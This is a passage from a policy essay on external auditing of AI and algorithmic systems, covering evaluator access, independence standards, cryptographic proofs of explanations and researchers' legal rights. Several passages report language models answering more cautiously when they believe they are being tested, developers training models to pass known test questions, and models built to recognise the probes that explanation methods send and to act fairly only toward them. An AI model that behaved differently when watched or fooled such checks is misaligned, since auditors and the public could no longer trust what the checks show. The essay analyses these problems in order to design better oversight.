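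The main argument for white-box access is that questioning a model can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor could ask it thousands of questions, find no flattery, and still miss the wording that triggers it. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could check whether the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it didn't, it could hardly tailor its answers to them. Three of the researchers behind this argument worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and benefits from better access, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

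*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access, which it treats as the necessary minimum. Testing a model's outputs gives direct evidence of how it behaves, works on any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks. Black-box access may be enough for a loan model, because an examiner can use invented applicants to test for unequal treatment.

This kind of evidence is weaker when language models recognise that they are being tested, and Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators therefore need deeper access. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports a related finding by Transluce that models gave more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Transluce also found that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning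 that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

Developers object that deep access could leak their models, which would harm the public as well as the company, since a stolen model could reach criminals. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work either through a remote interface that never releases the weights or in a secure room on the company's premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They also think a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors for some secrets, because rivals regularly try to recruit them.

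Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that an evaluator may need to hide its test questions from the developer. A developer that knew them could train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault.

The rules so far leave much of this to the companies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of AI developers, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate". Both wordings are loose enough that a developer that doesn't want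 to open its model can agree with them.

### Standards for independence

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had promised to let evaluators in, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

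1. Evaluators control what they write, and they neither belong to AI companies nor do other significant business with them.
2. Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise and lets them disclose their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
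5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's pilots clearly fall short of the fifth condition. The third condition is harder to apply. It allows companies to redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security, privacy, customers' information and public safety. Anthropic could probably have justified most of its redactions of METR's report as protecting intellectual property, because it said the details would help competitors. A stricter rule would let a neutral person decide whether each redaction was necessary.

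Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI, and they would gain work and influence if companies accepted the letter. But others, such as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, have much less to gain, and most of the letter's conditions would make an evaluator's job more demanding.

The letter cites AEF-1, a fuller standard that the forum also publishes, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR and Transluce were among the first to use it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. In his reading, the check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He also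 says it lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies and is lenient about family and friends.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. A rule could bar evaluators from working for a company for a year after assessing it. Apollo Research already removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of it. People often defend looser rules by saying there are too few experts. A commenter on the blog post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* compares evaluators to financial regulators, who need people who understand banks and so end up exchanging staff with them. The same commenter thought evaluators' fear of losing access to the models was a much better criticism. Bak-Coleman also lists this fear as a problem that AEF-1 can't address, and no disclosure form will remove it while the company decides which evaluators to invite.

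Working inside a company for months may also make an evaluator too friendly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." The Gujarat results show that better incentives can overcome an auditor's loyalty to a client, but they are only partly reassuring because those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, so keeping them at a distance would hinder their work. Rotating individual auditors while keeping the same auditing organisation might preserve most of what it has learned.

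### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and asks how to make sure that access produces useful results. A company can grant generous access and still leave the public with nothing to examine. Chiodo similarly argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, applies the distinction to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. He credits the companies for disclosing them but notes that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

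Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators use their access to test a developer's safety claims. The developer makes a specific claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it and reports the result publicly. Apollo takes the idea partly from auditing in other high-stakes industries. It warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

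Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, thinks this is the wrong order, because people need a shared understanding of the risk and of how well companies' precautions work before they can set safety standards. In her view, companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company makes claims that cover all the important questions. She wants investigators to work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

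She expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn about each other's safety methods, which they rarely share in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less from moving fast than the companies' employees, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

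The two approaches suit different questions. Checking claims works when the claim is precise, such as "our monitors cover every agent that can edit code", and it commits the company to a statement that can be proved false. But it lets the company choose what gets checked. If a developer claimed nothing about its unreleased models, the evaluator would have nothing to disprove. Cotra's approach avoids this problem, but it calls for companies to share the material they most want to keep private. She accepts that full transparency is impossible, and says that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack left out its prompts and code.

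A stronger objection is that some evidence, such as Anthropic's methods for speeding up its research, is dangerous to publish. This is a good reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker reason to withhold information about how well a company's safety monitors work, which is mostly what Cotra wants to know. However, a company's lawyers may disagree about what to withhold.

GovAI recommends assessing companies continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. A fixed schedule would also make it easier for readers to notice a missing report and ask why it didn't appear.

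### Limiting the choice of explanation

The problem for our refused borrower is instead that the bank chooses the explanation. One way to remove that choice is to require an interpretable model, such as a published table of points. The bank then can't emphasise income and hide debt, because the applicant can see both.

Simple models can be as accurate as complex ones, despite the usual objection that they are less so. Rudin and her colleagues found that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. A court using such rules could have told Loomis exactly how each of his previous arrests counted. But Blattner and colleagues' results on credit files favoured a complex model under well-chosen conditions. Simple models also can't replace language models, because nobody knows how to build a chatbot from a table of points.

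A published table is also easier to copy and game, and publishing it doesn't settle whether the rule is lawful. The requirement therefore makes the most sense when the decision is serious and depends on a few inputs that people can't easily fake.

Where lenders keep complex models, a regulator could choose the explanation method before anyone applies for a loan. American rules let lenders choose which applicants to compare a refused applicant with. A regulator could remove that choice, for example by requiring a comparison with applicants who only just passed. In the earlier example, the bank would then have to name debt as the main reason. The regulator could also fix the number and order of the reasons.

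Even when the explanation method is fixed in advance, a bank can adapt its model to it. LIME and SHAP work by sending the model many slightly altered applicant profiles, some of them unlike any real person's. A dishonest bank could build a model that recognises these artificial profiles and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that adversaries can exploit explanation methods in this way. To counter this, an examiner could vary the tests without notice, as the engineering colleges did with their visits. Fixing the method in advance protects applicants from a bank that would choose whichever method gives convenient reasons, but catching a bank that builds a deceptive model requires inspecting the model or its real decisions.

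### What a cryptographic proof can establish

An applicant who receives an explanation can't normally tell whether it came from the model that refused them. Cryptography offers a way to check this without revealing the model. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from its model. The string reveals nothing about the model, and the bank can't later pass off a different model as the one behind it.
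2. When the bank refuses someone, it computes the decision and the explanation. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data showing that it carried out a stated calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it.
3. The applicant, or software that a consumer group provides, checks the proof against the published commitment.

In *ExpProof* (2025), Chhavi Yadav, Dan Boneh and colleagues built a system of this kind for versions of LIME. They presented it as a response to Bordt and colleagues' argument that explanations fail when the parties are opponents. It worked with small neural networks and with random forests, which combine many simple decision trees. Lenders often use models like these. Proofs for a large language model would require far more computing power.

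A valid proof shows that the committed model produced this score from these inputs, and that the stated method produced this explanation of the score. If every applicant checks against the same public string, the bank can't secretly use a harsher model for some of them. This would have helped Loomis or the Houston teachers, whose opponents relied on trade secrecy, because the developer could have proved something about the calculation without disclosing it.

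But the proof doesn't show that the explanation is good. In the two-comparison example, the bank did both calculations correctly, so it could produce one valid proof that income was the main reason and another that debt was, then send the one it preferred. A model that fools LIME would also pass, since the behavior that fools LIME is part of the model. The proof also can't show that the applicant's data are true, that the model is lawful, or that a loan officer followed the score.

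LIME picks its altered applicants at random, so a bank could rerun it a hundred times and choose the most convenient result to prove. To prevent this, the random numbers would have to come from a source the bank doesn't control.

Cryptographic proofs are therefore most useful when a regulator has fixed the method and the remaining danger is that the bank secretly uses a different one. An examiner who checks 60 letters at random would give much of the same assurance with less effort, but a proof has the advantage that applicants wouldn't have to trust the examiner.

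### Rights for people outside the company

All the arrangements so far depend on a company or a regulator appointing someone. Independent researchers often find faults without being appointed, but they take legal risks. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the NTIA, a US government agency, lists claims for breach of copyright, breach of contract and getting round a company's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies, adds that users need accounts, which the company can restrict. A researcher who publishes an embarrassing result could therefore lose access to the model.

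Several people who submitted comments to the NTIA proposed a safe harbour, legal protection for research into AI's risks. Companies can fairly object that attackers would claim to be researchers. The protection could depend on conduct that an attacker would avoid, such as reporting a flaw to the company promptly and leaving other people's data alone. Even with a safe harbour, researchers would see only what a customer can see, not the inside of the model.

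Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who study risks to society, such as effects on elections or children, can apply to a national authority for a platform's internal data. The authority checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and will publish their results for free. It then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, and if it objects, it must propose an alternative.

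This reverses the arrangement at the AI companies, since the platform can object but an authority decides. The full procedure has operated only since October 2025, so there is little evidence yet about its results. However, the European Commission did fine the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 doesn't cover a bank's loan model, and an applicant who is refused a loan can't use it to investigate the decision.

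The court cases showed that affected people need someone to act for them. European data-protection law lets non-profit organisations bring complaints on people's behalf, and countries may also let them complain without waiting for a victim to come forward. This option matters most for discrimination, which victims often can't see.

In Germany, elected works councils represent employees, and since 2021 employment law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess its employer's use of AI. The employer pays for the expert, although the two sides must agree on the details. In the Gujarat experiment, the plants neither chose nor paid their auditors. The German rule suggests that taking away only the choice may sometimes be enough, if the expert answers to the people affected. Nobody has tested this with an experiment like Gujarat's.

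Representatives also have their own interests. A union works for its members and may care less about applicants an algorithm rejected. A legal charity may prefer a case that sets a precedent to one that gets its client a loan. These conflicts are reasons to allow several kinds of representative, but they hardly justify leaving applicants without one.

### Regulators' interests

Most of these remedies give more power to a public authority, whose interests may also differ from the public's. Gujarat's regulator had asked the researchers for help, so the experiment shows what is possible with a willing authority. Yet even this regulator's officials had treated the old audit reports as largely useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing in part that the regulator never followed them up. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation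 in India* credits researchers who kept promoting the findings inside Indian government agencies, so the state might not have adopted the reform without prompting.

An authority that lacks expertise can become dependent on the companies it supervises. If only the developer's engineers understand a test, officials will tend to accept their account of it. Officials may also hope to work in the industry later, or want their country's companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals. They can be influenced in these ways without being corrupt. An authority that has approved a model also has a reason to play down evidence that the approval was a mistake, as a developer does.

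The EU's AI Office has begun to address the shortage of expertise by considering which outside experts it could rely on. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on the qualifications and independence that such evaluators should have. Using outsiders helps only if the office can tell when they are wrong, so it would still need some experts of its own.

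Secrecy is a further problem. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the US government was still withholding information about how it tests advanced models, months after officials had gone through the framework with the companies. The test questions may have to stay secret, but the government could publish other parts of a framework without revealing them, such as which models officials test, what counts as a failure and what happens after one.

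Without that information, the public can't tell a strict regulator from a lenient one, though the companies can because they have seen the framework. Like the applicant, the public is given a decision, this time by the government, with no way to check the reasons for it.

The remedies for captured auditors apply to regulators too. Another body can repeat a sample of a regulator's checks, as New York's State Comptroller did with checks under the city's hiring law. Legislators can see secret material on the public's behalf, and courts can hear complaints about an authority that fails to act. Publishing past test results after a delay would pose little security risk and would let outsiders compare what officials approved with how the models later behaved.
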